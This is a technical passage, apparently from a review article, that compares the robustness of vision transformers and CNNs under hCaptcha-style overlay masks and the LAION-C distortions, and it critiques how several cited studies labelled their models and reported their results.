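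RoBERTa is a language model, and Jabary and colleagues included it because they expected it to resist adversarial attacks. It can't classify photographs by itself. In OpenCLIP's documentation, the name refers to the text encoder of a CLIP model, which turns the class names into vectors. The image encoder is an ordinary ViT, a ViT-B with 32-pixel patches in the base versions and a ViT-H in the large one. A mask changes only the photograph, so a robust text encoder wouldn't help. Jabary and colleagues were therefore comparing two ViTs when they remarked that RoBERTa did worse than ViT despite its supposed robustness.

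The paper calls its ViT-L model "ViT-L-14-378", a name that isn't in OpenCLIP's list. The list has ViT-L models with 224-pixel and 336-pixel input, trained on various datasets. The research group has also published a ViT-L further trained on these masks, ETH-DISCO's *robustified CLIP ViT-L/14@336px using hcaptcha masks*. Nothing indicates that this was the model in the table, and the paper leaves training on masks to future work. But until someone identifies the model in the table, its 29.88-point drop is weak evidence about ordinary ViTs.

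All the models appear to be CLIP models, so the experiment doesn't directly test classifiers that learned from ImageNet's labels. But their shared training method makes them easier to compare, and the corrected model labels allow two comparisons that the original ones obscured.

### Closer comparisons

RoBERTa-L and ViT-H have nearly the same image encoder. RoBERTa-L's was trained on LAION-2B, a set of about two billion web images with English captions, and takes 224-pixel input. ViT-H's, from Apple, was trained on five billion images selected by a filtering network from a much larger pool, and takes 378-pixel input. At full size and 50% opacity, RoBERTa-L lost 13 points more than ViT-H under circles, 18 more under diamonds and 21 more under squares. Training data and input resolution can therefore make a large difference even when the architecture hardly changes, but the experiment can't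 separate their effects because both changed together.

The transformer RoBERTa-B lost more accuracy than either CNN under circles and squares, and only ResNet did worse under diamonds. It has the smallest image encoder in the table and the largest patches, which fits with the poor results Zimmerli and colleagues found for 32-pixel patches.

The best test of architecture is the comparison of RoBERTa-L with ConvNeXt. Both image encoders were trained on LAION-2B. Judging by the names of the weights, training used about 32 billion images for the transformer and 34 billion for the CNN, counting repeats. This pair is much more closely matched than ViT-H and ResNet, although ConvNeXt's training included extra augmentation and its input size, 256 pixels according to OpenCLIP, is slightly larger than the transformer's.

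On full-size photographs, the transformer lost less accuracy than ConvNeXt in 14 of the 15 combinations of shape and opacity. The exception was circles at 50% opacity, where the transformer lost 62.89 points and ConvNeXt lost 62.11. The largest gap was 9 points, for diamonds at 50%. The transformer might have done a little better with other masks, because the team chose the density and the range of opacities by testing a CLIP model with a ViT.

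The best evidence in this experiment that transformer architecture helps under periodic masks is a lead of up to 9 points in one pair of models. That lead is much smaller than the 61-point gap between ViT-H and ResNet under diamonds, and no larger than the differences that training and resolution seem to make. It is also inconsistent on the 128-pixel photographs. At 50% opacity, the transformer lost a smaller share of its clean accuracy than ConvNeXt under diamonds (64% against 72%) but a larger share under squares (92% against 87%).

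## Thirty-six models under the same masks

In the most closely matched pair in the 2024 experiment, a transformer did slightly better than a CNN, but that was only one pair. In September 2025, Zimmerli and colleagues published a much broader comparison, testing 36 models on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs with the same masks laid over them. A modern CNN, ConvNeXt-L, resisted the masks much better than plain ViTs, including one with 55% more parameters, but on average it did worse than SwinV2-L, a transformer of the same size.

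With so many photographs, the sampling error of an ASR near 50% is only about a quarter of a percentage point. But the team tested only one trained copy of each model, so the results don't show how much the ASR would change if a model were retrained with the same recipe.

### The models and the tests

All the models were pretrained, apart from a few that needed a final linear layer, and each used its own standard resizing and cropping. Only three are CNNs or mainly convolutional: ResNet50, ConvNeXt-L and YOLO11m-cls, a classifier from a family best known for object detection. The other 33 use transformers. ResNet50 and YOLO11m-cls are also two of the three smallest models, so comparing the average CNN result with the average transformer result would mostly mean comparing small models with large ones.

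The team altered the photographs in six ways:

- random changes of hue, saturation, contrast or brightness;
- hCaptcha-style circles at about 20%, 31%, 43% and 55% opacity;
- seven polygon masks at 25% to 50% opacity;
- objects cut out of 2,055 photographs and placed on a black or noisy background;
- the corruptions of ImageNet-C;
- the artistic depictions in ImageNet-R.

The overall score is the average of the six categories, so masks make up a third of it.

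For ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, the team used the cruder ratio, which is about 3 points too low. The gap comes from answers that change from wrong to right, which Wei, Zhang and colleagues call corrections in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026). For a model with 80% clean accuracy, this gap means corrections make up about 2.5% of all photographs. The mask results don't have this problem because the team had the clean original of every masked photograph.

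### Plain ViTs, a modern CNN and Swin

The table gives the average ASR under circles and under polygons, and the highest ASR under any single mask. The five models with 14 million training images were trained on ImageNet-21k and then ImageNet-1k. BEiT-L is a ViT pretrained to predict the contents of hidden patches.

| | Parameters | Training images | Clean accuracy | Circles | Polygons | Worst mask |
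|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 88 million | 14 million | 80.3% | 45.7% | 61.9% | 90.4% |
| ViT-L/16 | 307 million | 14 million | 85.0% | 54.0% | 44.1% | 91.1% |
| BEiT-L | 307 million | 14 million | 87.2% | 35.5% | 32.9% | 71.0% |
| ConvNeXt-L (CNN) | 198 million | 14 million | 85.7% | 31.8% | 21.2% | 49.6% |
| SwinV2-L | 198 million | 14 million | 87.2% | 9.5% | 17.0% | 47.2% |
| ResNet50 (CNN) | 26 million | 1.2 million | 80.0% | 80.4% | 81.9% | 99.6% |
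| ViT-MAE | 112 million | 1.2 million | 52.3% | 90.4% | 89.1% | 99.6% |

ConvNeXt-L and ViT-L/16 have similar clean accuracy, but ConvNeXt-L's ASR is more than 22 points lower under both kinds of mask. SwinV2-L's ASR is lower than ConvNeXt-L's by another 22 points under circles, but by only 4 under polygons and 2 on the worst mask. Because plain ViTs and Swin fall on opposite sides of the CNN, "transformer" is too broad a category to predict how a model will do.

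ConvNeXt-L and SwinV2-L both start from 4-pixel patches and merge them step by step into coarser maps, while a plain ViT keeps its 16-pixel patches throughout. Keeping fine detail for longer might make it easier to separate a mask's outlines from the photograph. It can't be enough by itself, because ResNet50 also starts with fine detail and failed almost completely under the stronger masks.

ViT-MAE had the highest average ASR of all 36 models under both circles and polygons. It learned by reconstructing photographs with most of their patches missing, so its result fits the earlier argument that robustness to missing patches is different from robustness to an overlay. But the team froze the network and trained only a linear layer on top, which also left it with poor accuracy on clean images. Full fine-tuning might give a very different result. DINOv1, another frozen ViT trained on the same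 1.2 million photographs, had an ASR of 71.9% under circles and 69.2% under polygons, somewhat better than ResNet50.

DINOv2-S, with 23 million parameters and 80.9% clean accuracy, is the best small transformer to compare with ResNet50. Its ASR was 60.2% under circles and 39.7% under polygons, 20 and 42 points below ResNet50's. However, its makers trained it on over 100 times as many photographs and had it imitate their largest model, so the gap can't be attributed to its architecture.

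### How the pattern changes the ranking

The averages hide large differences between masks. Under the faintest circles, ConvNeXt-L and the two plain ViTs are within about 3 points of one another. They separate as the circles become more opaque:

| Circle opacity | 20% | 31% | 43% | 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 40.5% | 83.7% | 97.7% | 99.6% |
| ViT-L/16 | 16.8% | 39.0% | 69.0% | 91.1% |
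| ViT-B/16 | 15.1% | 29.4% | 55.0% | 83.4% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 13.7% | 25.9% | 37.8% | 49.6% |
| SwinV2-L | 6.8% | 8.8% | 10.2% | 12.2% |

The gap between ConvNeXt-L and ViT-L/16 depends on how opaque the circles are: it is almost zero with faint circles and 41 points with the most opaque ones. ResNet50's last two figures mostly reflect a floor effect.

The spacing of the shapes matters even more for some models. The next table compares polygon grids with four and seven positions per row, all at 50% opacity. BEiTv2-B is a later version of BEiT, tested here in the variant trained only on ImageNet-1k photographs, and DINOv2-G is the largest DINOv2 model.

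| | Triangles, 4 per row | Triangles, 7 per row | Hexagons, 4 per row | Hexagons, 7 per row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 15.8% | 67.6% | 53.6% | 75.3% |
| SwinV2-L | 7.9% | 25.8% | 17.6% | 47.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 15.9% | 18.7% | 30.2% | 43.2% |
| BEiTv2-B | 17.9% | 32.4% | 77.9% | 68.7% |
| DINOv2-G | 5.8% | 8.6% | 9.8% | 18.3% |

Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L have nearly the same ASR on the sparse triangles. When the density increases to seven triangles per row, Swin-L's ASR rises by 52 points and ConvNeXt-L's by 3. Both models received the same photographs with the same increase in outline length, so the effect of false edges must depend on the network. BEiTv2-B has a different weakness. Its ASR rises by 60 points when hexagons replace triangles at four per row, then falls when the hexagons become denser.

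Whether ConvNeXt-L or SwinV2-L does better on polygons also depends on the choice of masks. ConvNeXt-L, the CNN, has the lower ASR on both dense grids, and SwinV2-L on all five sparse ones. SwinV2-L therefore has the lower average ASR across all the polygon masks, 17.0% against 21.2%. On the two dense grids alone, ConvNeXt-L has the lower average, 31.0% against 36.5%.

Zimmerli and colleagues found that, of the six kinds of alteration, masks produced the highest ASR for every model. The worst mask tended to be the same within a family. It was the most opaque circles for all the DINOv2 models and the dense hexagons for both Swin models. An attacker who knew only a model's family could often pick a mask close to the worst one in the set.

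### Model size and training data across the collection

To look for general trends, the team fitted straight lines to the overall ASR against the logarithm of the number of training images or parameters. On average, the ASR was 3.16 points lower with ten times as many training images and 13.39 points lower with ten times as many parameters.

These two figures overlap, because larger models usually have larger training sets. The correlation between the two sizes is 0.59, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The team therefore also fitted both sizes at once:

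$$\mathrm{ASR}=137.67-0.46\log_{10}D-12.53\log_{10}M$$

Here $D$ is the number of training images, $M$ is the number of parameters, and the ASR is in percent. In this fit, training on ten times as many images lowers the ASR by only 0.46 points if the number of parameters stays the same.

The correlation explains where the rest of the 3.16 points went. In this collection, a model with ten times as much data has about 1.64 times as many parameters on average, and the base-10 logarithm of 1.64 is about 0.216. The one-variable slope combines the direct association with the one that runs through model size:

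$$-0.46+0.216\times(-12.53)\approx-3.16$$

About 85% of the apparent benefit of more data therefore comes from the models with more data also being larger.

The fits cover all six categories, and the results under masks don't follow them closely. When the calculation is repeated for each category with the published results, ten times as much data gives a drop of about 11 points on ImageNet-R, but only 1.3 points under circles and 3.6 under polygons. ImageNet-R accounts for about 60% of the overall data trend, probably because huge web collections contain many paintings and drawings.

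When the formula includes both model size and dataset size, a model with ten times as many parameters tends to have an ASR about 20 points lower under circles and 24 points lower under polygons. Ten times as much data is associated with an ASR about 3 points higher under circles and 2 points higher under polygons, but given the scatter, these increases can't be distinguished from no effect. Together, the two sizes explain only about 16% of the variation between models under circles and 23% under polygons. Most of the variation must therefore come from the architecture, the training method, the choice of images or the input resolution.

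Individual models fall far from the team's overall line. The line predicts an ASR of about 30% for SwinV2-L, but the actual figure is 16.8%. For ViT-L/32, a large ViT with 32-pixel patches, it predicts about 28%, but the actual figure is 39.7%.

The collection is also too uneven for a formula to isolate a cause. Every model with more than 2.5 billion training images has at least 200 million parameters, so there is no small model trained on as much data for comparison. For CLIP and the similar SigLIP models, the parameter counts also include the text network, which doesn't process the photograph. SigLIP2-B has 375 million parameters and SigLIP-B has 203 million, but both use a base-size ViT for images, and nearly all the difference is in the text network.

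Even the data trend depends on how the models are grouped. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted models trained on web-crawled images separately from the others, each group's ASR fell by about 4.4 points for every tenfold increase in data, compared with 3.16 points in the combined fit. The combined line is flatter because the web-crawled datasets are generally larger, but models trained on them have an ASR nearly 7 points higher at any given data size. The team also extended the separate lines to an ASR of zero, which the non-web models would reach at about 263 trillion images. The largest dataset in the study has 22 billion, so this extrapolation only illustrates how slowly ASR falls.

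The comparison of training methods has a similar weakness. Across all six categories, contrastive models such as CLIP had an average ASR of 27.9%, compared with 34.3% for supervised models, which learned from class labels. Under circles alone, the averages were nearly equal, at 50.6% and 50.4%.

### Pairs that differ in fewer ways

Comparisons within a family remove some of these problems. Each row of the table gives the average ASR before and after the change.

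| Change | Models | Circles | Polygons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 to 1,140 million parameters | DINOv2-S and DINOv2-G | 60.2% → 13.4% | 39.7% → 8.1% |
| 86 to 307 million parameters | BEiT-B and BEiT-L | 45.7% → 35.5% | 44.5% → 32.9% |
| 88 to 307 million parameters | ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/32 | 65.5% → 64.1% | 63.3% → 62.2% |
| 1.2 to 14 million images | Two versions of BEiTv2-B | 30.9% → 24.4% | 34.0% → 29.0% |
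| 16- to 32-pixel patches | ViT-L/16 and ViT-L/32 | 54.0% → 64.1% | 44.1% → 62.2% |
| More parameters and higher resolution | ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16 | 45.7% → 54.0% | 61.9% → 44.1% |

DINOv2 gives the clearest evidence that size can help. All four of its models were trained on the same 142 million selected photographs, and the middle two, with 87 million and 306 million parameters, had ASRs of 41.9% and 21.2% under circle masks. The smaller models were trained to imitate the largest, so the series shows how much of the largest model's robustness a small network can reproduce. Small networks trained independently might do better or worse.

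Model size made almost no difference to robustness among the ViTs with 32-pixel patches. ViT-L/32 has three and a half times as many parameters as ViT-B/32, and both take 384-pixel input, but its ASR was only about one percentage point lower. Its clean accuracy was no higher, at 81.0% against 81.2%. Extra parameters may improve robustness to masks only when the training makes good use of them.

The two BEiTv2 models have the same architecture, and the additional fine-tuning on ImageNet-21k lowered the averages by 5 to 7 points. Most of the polygon improvement came from the sparse hexagons, where the ASR fell from 77.9% to 49.9%. Under sparse triangles at 50% opacity, the ASR rose slightly, from 17.9% to 20.7%. The first model also learned indirectly from more than its 1.2 million training images, because BEiTv2's pre-training uses the outputs of a CLIP model as targets, and that CLIP model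 was trained on about 400 million captioned images.

The effect of resolution is harder to judge because no pair of models in the collection differs only in resolution. ViT-L/16 takes 384-pixel images and ViT-B/16 takes 224-pixel images, so the models in the last row differ in both resolution and size. ViT-L/16 did better under polygons, as expected of a larger model, but worse under circles at every opacity. With 16-pixel patches, the higher resolution gives 24 tokens per row instead of 14, so each shape in the mask is spread over more tokens. This might change the shape's effect, but other differences in training might also change it.

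ViT-B/32's patches are twice as wide in pixels as ViT-B/16's, but its input is also larger, so each patch covers one twelfth of the photograph's width, compared with one fourteenth for ViT-B/16. The two models have the same number of parameters and nearly the same clean accuracy, yet their ASRs differ by 20 points under circles and are almost equal under polygons. Higher input resolution doesn't guarantee more robustness to circles, although SwinV2-L did very well with 384-pixel input.

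Training accounts for the largest difference between models of nearly identical architecture. ViT-L/16, BEiT-L and DINOv2-L are all large ViTs with 306 or 307 million parameters and patches of 14 or 16 pixels. Their ASRs were 54.0%, 35.5% and 21.2% under circles, and 44.1%, 32.9% and 10.9% under polygons. The range is about 33 points under each mask type, wider than the 22 points between ConvNeXt-L and either SwinV2-L or ViT-L/16. The three models differ in training method, and DINOv2-L was also trained on ten times as much data, so the comparison doesn't show which part of the training mattered.

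Zimmerli and colleagues list Swin-L as trained only on ImageNet-1k and suggest that its architecture and training may compensate for the small dataset. The label is probably wrong, so Swin-L may not show that a good architecture can replace data. Its public versions were trained on ImageNet-21k first, as was the one that Pinto and colleagues tested.

### CLIP models with different training data

Five of the CLIP models use the same size of ViT with 14-pixel patches and differ mainly in their training images. MetaCLIP, DataComp and DFN are different ways of selecting captioned images from the web. Two of the five models are listed with a slightly different activation function, so even this group isn't perfectly matched.

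| Training data | Images | Clean accuracy | Circles, 20% opacity | Circles, 55% opacity | All circles | All polygons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 400 million | 70.8% | 25.6% | 78.2% | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| MetaCLIP, small | 400 million | 72.3% | 23.2% | 83.0% | 53.3% | 37.2% |
| MetaCLIP, full | 2.5 billion | 74.2% | 18.8% | 77.3% | 46.7% | 35.3% |
| DataComp | 1.4 billion | 76.9% | 17.4% | 80.9% | 48.0% | 35.8% |
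| DFN | 2 billion | 78.9% | 15.0% | 87.7% | 50.4% | 37.9% |

Under faint circles, the models rank exactly by clean accuracy, with the most accurate having the lowest ASR. Under the most opaque circles, the most accurate model, DFN, has the highest ASR. It kept about 9.7% of all the photographs correct, compared with about 15.4% for OpenAI's model, not counting any that went from wrong to right, so its higher clean accuracy doesn't explain its higher ASR.

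Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that DFN's filtering network may have removed pictures of partly covered objects. A larger CLIP model trained on five billion DFN images had a similar profile, with an ASR of 11.8% under the faintest circles and 86.8% under the most opaque. The ViT-H that Jabary and colleagues tested, which was very likely also trained on DFN data, had a similar profile too. The filtering explanation is still a guess, since nobody has counted the covered objects in the filtered data or trained a model with the removed pictures restored.

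Data made only a modest difference to the averages. The five models are within 7 points of one another under circles and 4 under polygons, although the largest dataset is six times the size of the smallest. MetaCLIP is the cleanest test of dataset size because both its datasets were selected by the same method. The larger one lowered the ASR by 6.6 points under circles and 1.9 under polygons, but raised it under both hexagon masks.

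A sixth model, EVA02-L, did best, with ASRs of 37.8% under circles and 29.7% under polygons. Zimmerli and colleagues treat it as another model with the same architecture and attribute its lead to training data from two sources. But EVA02 modifies the standard ViT and has its own pre-training method. The base-size models also weaken this explanation. EVA02-B was trained on data from the same two sources as EVA02-L, yet its ASRs of 53.6% and 51.2% were slightly worse than the 52.5% and 47.9% of a base-size CLIP model trained on DFN data.

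### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published results for DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, under these masks. *DINOv3* (2025) does report an ImageNet-C score of 19.6 for its largest model, compared with 24.1 for DINOv2-G (lower is better). The new model has about six times as many parameters, so the gain may come from size as well as the new training method.

The same work tests the effect of training more directly by comparing ConvNeXts trained to imitate its largest ViT with ConvNeXts trained on ImageNet's labels. With 256-pixel input, the ConvNeXt-L that imitated the ViT reached 81.3% accuracy on ImageNet-R, and the one trained on labels reached 58.4%. With 512-pixel input, the first rose to 82.4% and the second fell to 46.6%. A CNN can therefore become much more accurate by learning from a transformer, without any change to its architecture, and higher resolution can help or hurt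 depending on the training. Testing these two ConvNeXts on masked photographs would show whether the same is true of overlays.

DINOv2's lead extends to at least one other kind of covering. *PoseBench* (2026) tested whether image networks could find pictures of objects in a similar pose, including objects with less than a quarter of their surface visible. DINOv2's performance fell the least as more of the object was hidden, while BEiT and ViTs trained on labels fell the most. DINOv3 did slightly worse than DINOv2 when the test moved from computer-made templates to real photographs, so a newer model doesn't necessarily handle every kind of unfamiliar image better.

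Parameter count is also a poor guide to robustness among recent models that answer questions about images. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 such models under 133 settings, including a grid that hides parts of the picture. On a benchmark of everyday visual questions, it measured each model's average fall in accuracy as a share of the accuracy the model gained from seeing the image at all. The loss was 3.9% for Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters, 5.2% for the 8-billion version and 6.0% for InternVL3.5 with 14 billion.

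## Distortions made to be unlike web images

Robustness tests are most informative when the test images differ from anything in a model's training data. Such images are hard to find for models trained on billions of web images, because the web is full of blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that these models may do well on ImageNet-C mainly because its corruptions are familiar. Their replacement benchmark, also called LAION-C, uses six distortions that rarely occur online.

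Three of the six distortions resemble large overlays, and one of those three is a regular grid. The results are another test of whether transformers handle such changes better than CNNs. For the closest pair of large models, the overall scores are nearly equal, but the gaps on individual distortions are much larger, and each model scores higher on some of them.

### Why ImageNet-C became too easy

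Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* to measure robustness to new corruptions, so they asked researchers not to train on the ones in the test. Researchers could easily follow this rule when most models were trained on ImageNet's own photographs. They can't easily follow it when a model is trained on billions of web images, because nobody can check that many images for corruptions such as blur.

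Scores have improved greatly since then. ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error (mCE, lower is better) of 76.7 in 2019. By 2025, the largest model in *DINOv3* had reached 19.6, compared with 22.7 for PEcore and 30.0 for SigLIP 2, two networks trained on captioned web images. Little room for improvement remains, because the largest DINOv3 model misclassifies 11.6% of clean ImageNet photographs. The mCE divides a model's error rate by AlexNet's, which can't exceed 100%, so a model with that many errors would have an mCE of at least 11.6 even if corruption caused no additional errors.

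Familiarity isn't the only possible reason for the improvement, because the mCE also falls when a model simply makes fewer mistakes on clean photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore defined a second measure that subtracts the clean error rate:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}-E_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}$$

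By this measure, the ResNets were no more robust than AlexNet, and perhaps slightly less so. Their mCE was lower mostly because they were more accurate on clean images.

Li and colleagues give three kinds of evidence that their distortions are less familiar. They designed the distortions to be artificial. They also compared a network's internal features for distorted images with its features for web images. The usual measure for this is the Fréchet distance, which treats each set of features as a bell-shaped cloud with centre $\mu$ and spread $\Sigma$:

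$$d=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

The distance was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. The accuracy of large models also fell much more steeply on LAION-C as the distortions became stronger.

Greater severity alone would also produce the last two results. Covering 90% of an object changes a network's features and lowers its accuracy even if the training data included many partly hidden objects. The design of the distortions is more direct evidence that they are unlike web images, though photo mosaics and glitch art do exist on the web. A ViT-H did far better after training on the distortions, so many of the images must still contain enough information to classify them, and severity isn't the whole explanation.

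The two benchmarks also rank models fairly similarly. Across 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings, was 0.66. If there are no ties, about 83% of model pairs come in the same order on both benchmarks. ImageNet-C scores therefore still carry information about robustness to stranger distortions, or at least about a model's general quality.

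### The six distortions

The closest to a periodic mask is the luminance checkerboard, which divides the image into a 14 × 14 grid and makes alternate cells lighter and darker. Geometric Shapes scatters overlapping squares, circles, stars and other figures over the picture. Stickers does the same with 16-pixel squares cut from other ImageNet photographs. Each distortion has five levels:

| Level | Checkerboard: brightness shift (of 255) | Number of shapes | Object covered by shapes | Number of stickers | Object covered by stickers |
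|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 150 | 62% | 100 | 66% |
| 2 | 50–100 | 300 | 73% | 200 | 77% |
| 3 | 100–125 | 600 | 85% | 400 | 86% |
| 4 | 125–150 | 800 | 90% | 600 | 90% |
| 5 | 150–255 | 1,000 | 93% | 1,200 | 92% |

The coverage figures are estimates, and those for stickers look rough. If a program scatters 16-pixel squares evenly over a 224-pixel image, 100 of them should cover about 44% of the area away from the edges, and 1,200 should cover about 99.9%, so the highest level may leave almost none of the original photograph visible.

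A half-transparent mask weakens the photograph's contrast everywhere under its shapes, while the checkerboard adds or subtracts a fixed amount of brightness, which leaves the contrast within a cell intact until pixels reach pure black or white. At a shift of 50, most pixels keep their detail. At a shift of 200, a lightened cell keeps detail only where the photograph was darker than 55, and a darkened cell only where it was lighter than 200.

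The other three distortions rebuild or rearrange the picture:

- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the image with a small photograph of similar average colour. The description presents the setting $n$ as the number of tiles per side, but it rises from 4 to 28 as the test gets harder, so it must be the width of a tile in pixels.
- **Vertical Lines** redraws the image as short strokes, from 224 columns of strokes at the first level to 60 at the last.
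- **Glitched** moves rectangular regions sideways and shifts the colour channels apart.

Li and colleagues applied all of these to 4,368 ImageNet validation photographs, 273 for each of 16 broad classes such as dog, boat, chair and tool. This produced 131,040 distorted images. They used broad classes so that people could take the same test, and they removed photographs that fitted more than one class. Random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time.

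The team tested 58 models and designed the benchmark to detect differences of 3 points. This matches the standard calculation for two models with about 50% accuracy, if each sees 4,368 photographs and the test should find a real difference 80% of the time:

$$(1.96+0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.5\times0.5}{4368}}\approx 0.030$$

The calculation applies to one distortion at one level. Averages over all thirty combinations should be somewhat more precise, but they still come from only one trained copy of each model.

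### Transformers and CNNs on LAION-C

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five levels. The number after the slash in a transformer's name is its patch width in pixels.

| | All six | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers | Mosaic | Vertical Lines | Glitched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G/14 | 67.5 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 |
| EVA02-L/14 | 66.8 | 93.6 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 53.6 | 58.2 | 78.2 |
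| ViT-L/14 | 57.8 | 98.6 | 55.4 | 22.4 | 52.6 | 49.8 | 68.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | 57.3 | 88.2 | 64.4 | 24.6 | 45.2 | 51.2 | 69.8 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL (CNN) | 54.8 | 77.4 | 52.2 | 20.8 | 53.0 | 53.4 | 71.8 |
| BEiTv2-L/16 | 47.7 | 70.2 | 11.8 | 43.8 | 52.4 | 44.8 | 63.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 47.1 | 71.4 | 42.4 | 17.6 | 46.4 | 42.8 | 62.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B (CNN) | 42.3 | 54.2 | 50.4 | 23.2 | 37.6 | 43.8 | 44.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | 36.4 | 54.0 | 37.6 | 19.2 | 36.8 | 35.2 | 35.8 |
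| EfficientNet-B3 (CNN) | 33.2 | 45.2 | 37.6 | 12.2 | 32.4 | 31.8 | 40.2 |
| ResNet50 (CNN) | 19.9 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 20.8 |

ViT-H and ConvNeXt-XXL are the most useful large pair to compare. Both were pre-trained on LAION-2B with CLIP, much like the closest pair in the 2024 mask experiment, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Their overall scores differ by 2.5 points, less than the difference the benchmark was designed to detect, but the transformer leads by 10.8 points on the checkerboard and the CNN leads by 7.8 on Mosaic.

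ConvNeXt-XXL's lead over ViT-H on Mosaic doesn't seem to be a general advantage of convolution, because ViT-L/14 scores almost the same as ConvNeXt-XXL. ViT-H and ConvNeXt-XXL also aren't perfectly matched, since ViT-H had an extra round of fine-tuning on about 12,000 ImageNet classes, while ConvNeXt-XXL was fine-tuned only on the usual 1,000.

Two smaller models, ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/32, are closer in that respect. Both were pretrained on LAION-2B, went through the same two rounds of fine-tuning and take 384-pixel images. ConvNeXt-B, the CNN, scores higher on all six distortions and leads by 5.9 points overall. But ViT-B/16, which was pretrained on the much smaller ImageNet-21k and takes 224-pixel images, beats both. ViT-B/32's large patches may explain its poor result, as they may have done with Zimmerli and colleagues' masks.

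The enormous gap between ResNet50 and the large transformers is little evidence about architecture, because ResNet50 is far smaller and was trained only on ImageNet-1k. EfficientNet-B3, another CNN trained only on ImageNet-1k, scores 13 points higher than ResNet50 with about half as many parameters. Training can also matter a great deal within one CNN family. On the checkerboard, a Wide ResNet-50 trained with random image alterations scores 45.0%, while a deeper Wide ResNet-101 trained with an older recipe scores 22.8%.

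### Contradictory results for shapes and stickers

The scores for Geometric Shapes and Stickers are less reliable than the others. Li and colleagues also published ViT-H's accuracy at each level before any training on the distortions, and for these two the averages don't match the main results:

| Level | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 30.9% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 98.4% | 11.2% | 77.8% |
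| 3 | 95.1% | 6.7% | 28.7% |
| 4 | 90.7% | 6.6% | 14.9% |
| 5 | 56.6% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| Average of the levels | 88.1% | 12.3% | 45.4% |
| Main results | 88.2% | 64.4% | 24.6% |

Rounding explains the tiny difference for the checkerboard. In the main results, every image classifier's accuracy for a single distortion is a multiple of 0.2, as it would be if the team had rounded the accuracy at each of the five levels to a whole percentage and then averaged them. Applying this method to the ViT-H figures reproduces the main results exactly for the checkerboard, Mosaic, Vertical Lines and Glitched. For shapes it gives 12.4%, compared with 64.4% in the main results, and for stickers it gives 45.4%, compared with 24.6%.

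The columns can't simply have been swapped, because the two pairs of numbers have different values. The two sets of results probably come from different versions of the images, perhaps with a labelling mistake as well. BEiTv2's results suggest such a mistake. In the main results, almost every model does better on shapes than on stickers, but BEiTv2-L scores 11.8% on shapes and 43.8% on stickers, and BEiTv2-B scores 11.4% and 34.6%. Swapping the two columns for BEiTv2 would make its results follow the same pattern as most other models'. But BEiTv2-B was unusually weak against one hexagon mask in Zimmerli and colleagues' tests, so a real weakness to certain shapes is also possible.

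This affects one of the explanations Li and colleagues suggest, which is that models may handle covered objects well if their pre-training included predicting hidden parts of images. EVA-G and BEiTv2 both had such pre-training. EVA-G does best on both shapes and stickers. BEiTv2's results, as printed, support the explanation for stickers and contradict it for shapes, but swapping the columns would reverse this.

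The contradiction also affects the comparison of architectures. With the level-by-level figures, ViT-H's overall score falls from 57.3% to about 52.0%, below ConvNeXt-XXL's 54.8%. ConvNeXt-XXL's figures for the two distortions could also be wrong, so the safest comparison leaves both distortions out. On the remaining four, ViT-H averages 63.6% and ConvNeXt-XXL 63.9%, effectively a tie. The code and images are public, and rerunning the two models on shapes and stickers would show which figures are right.

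### Does it help if the grid matches the patches?

The checkerboard offers a rough test of alignment. On a 224-pixel image, each of its cells is 16 pixels wide, the same as a patch in ViT-B/16. Every patch then lies inside one cell. If the cell's brightness shifts by $\Delta_p$ and no pixel reaches black or white, the token becomes

$$t'_p=t_p+\Delta_p\,E\mathbf{1}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a patch filled with ones. The whole grid therefore moves tokens back and forth along a single direction, which later layers might easily learn to ignore. A ViT with 14-pixel patches has no such luck. Of its 256 patches, 240 contain a border between a lighter and a darker cell, so most tokens include a false edge.

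Contrary to what this suggests, the aligned model does worse. ViT-B/16 scores 71.4%, while ViT-L/14, which isn't aligned, scores 98.6%. The same is true of the other transformers. The table is based on the assumption that the distorted image exactly fills each model's input.

| | Input width | Patch width | Cell width | Checkerboard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 224 | 16 | 16 | 71.4% |
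| BEiTv2-B/16 | 224 | 16 | 16 | 68.2% |
| BEiTv2-L/16 | 224 | 16 | 16 | 70.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | 224 | 14 | 16 | 98.6% |
| ViT-H/14 | 336 | 14 | 24 | 88.2% |
| EVA02-L/14 | 448 | 14 | 32 | 93.6% |
| EVA-G/14 | 560 | 14 | 40 | 97.2% |
| ViT-B/32 | 384 | 32 | 27.4 | 54.0% |

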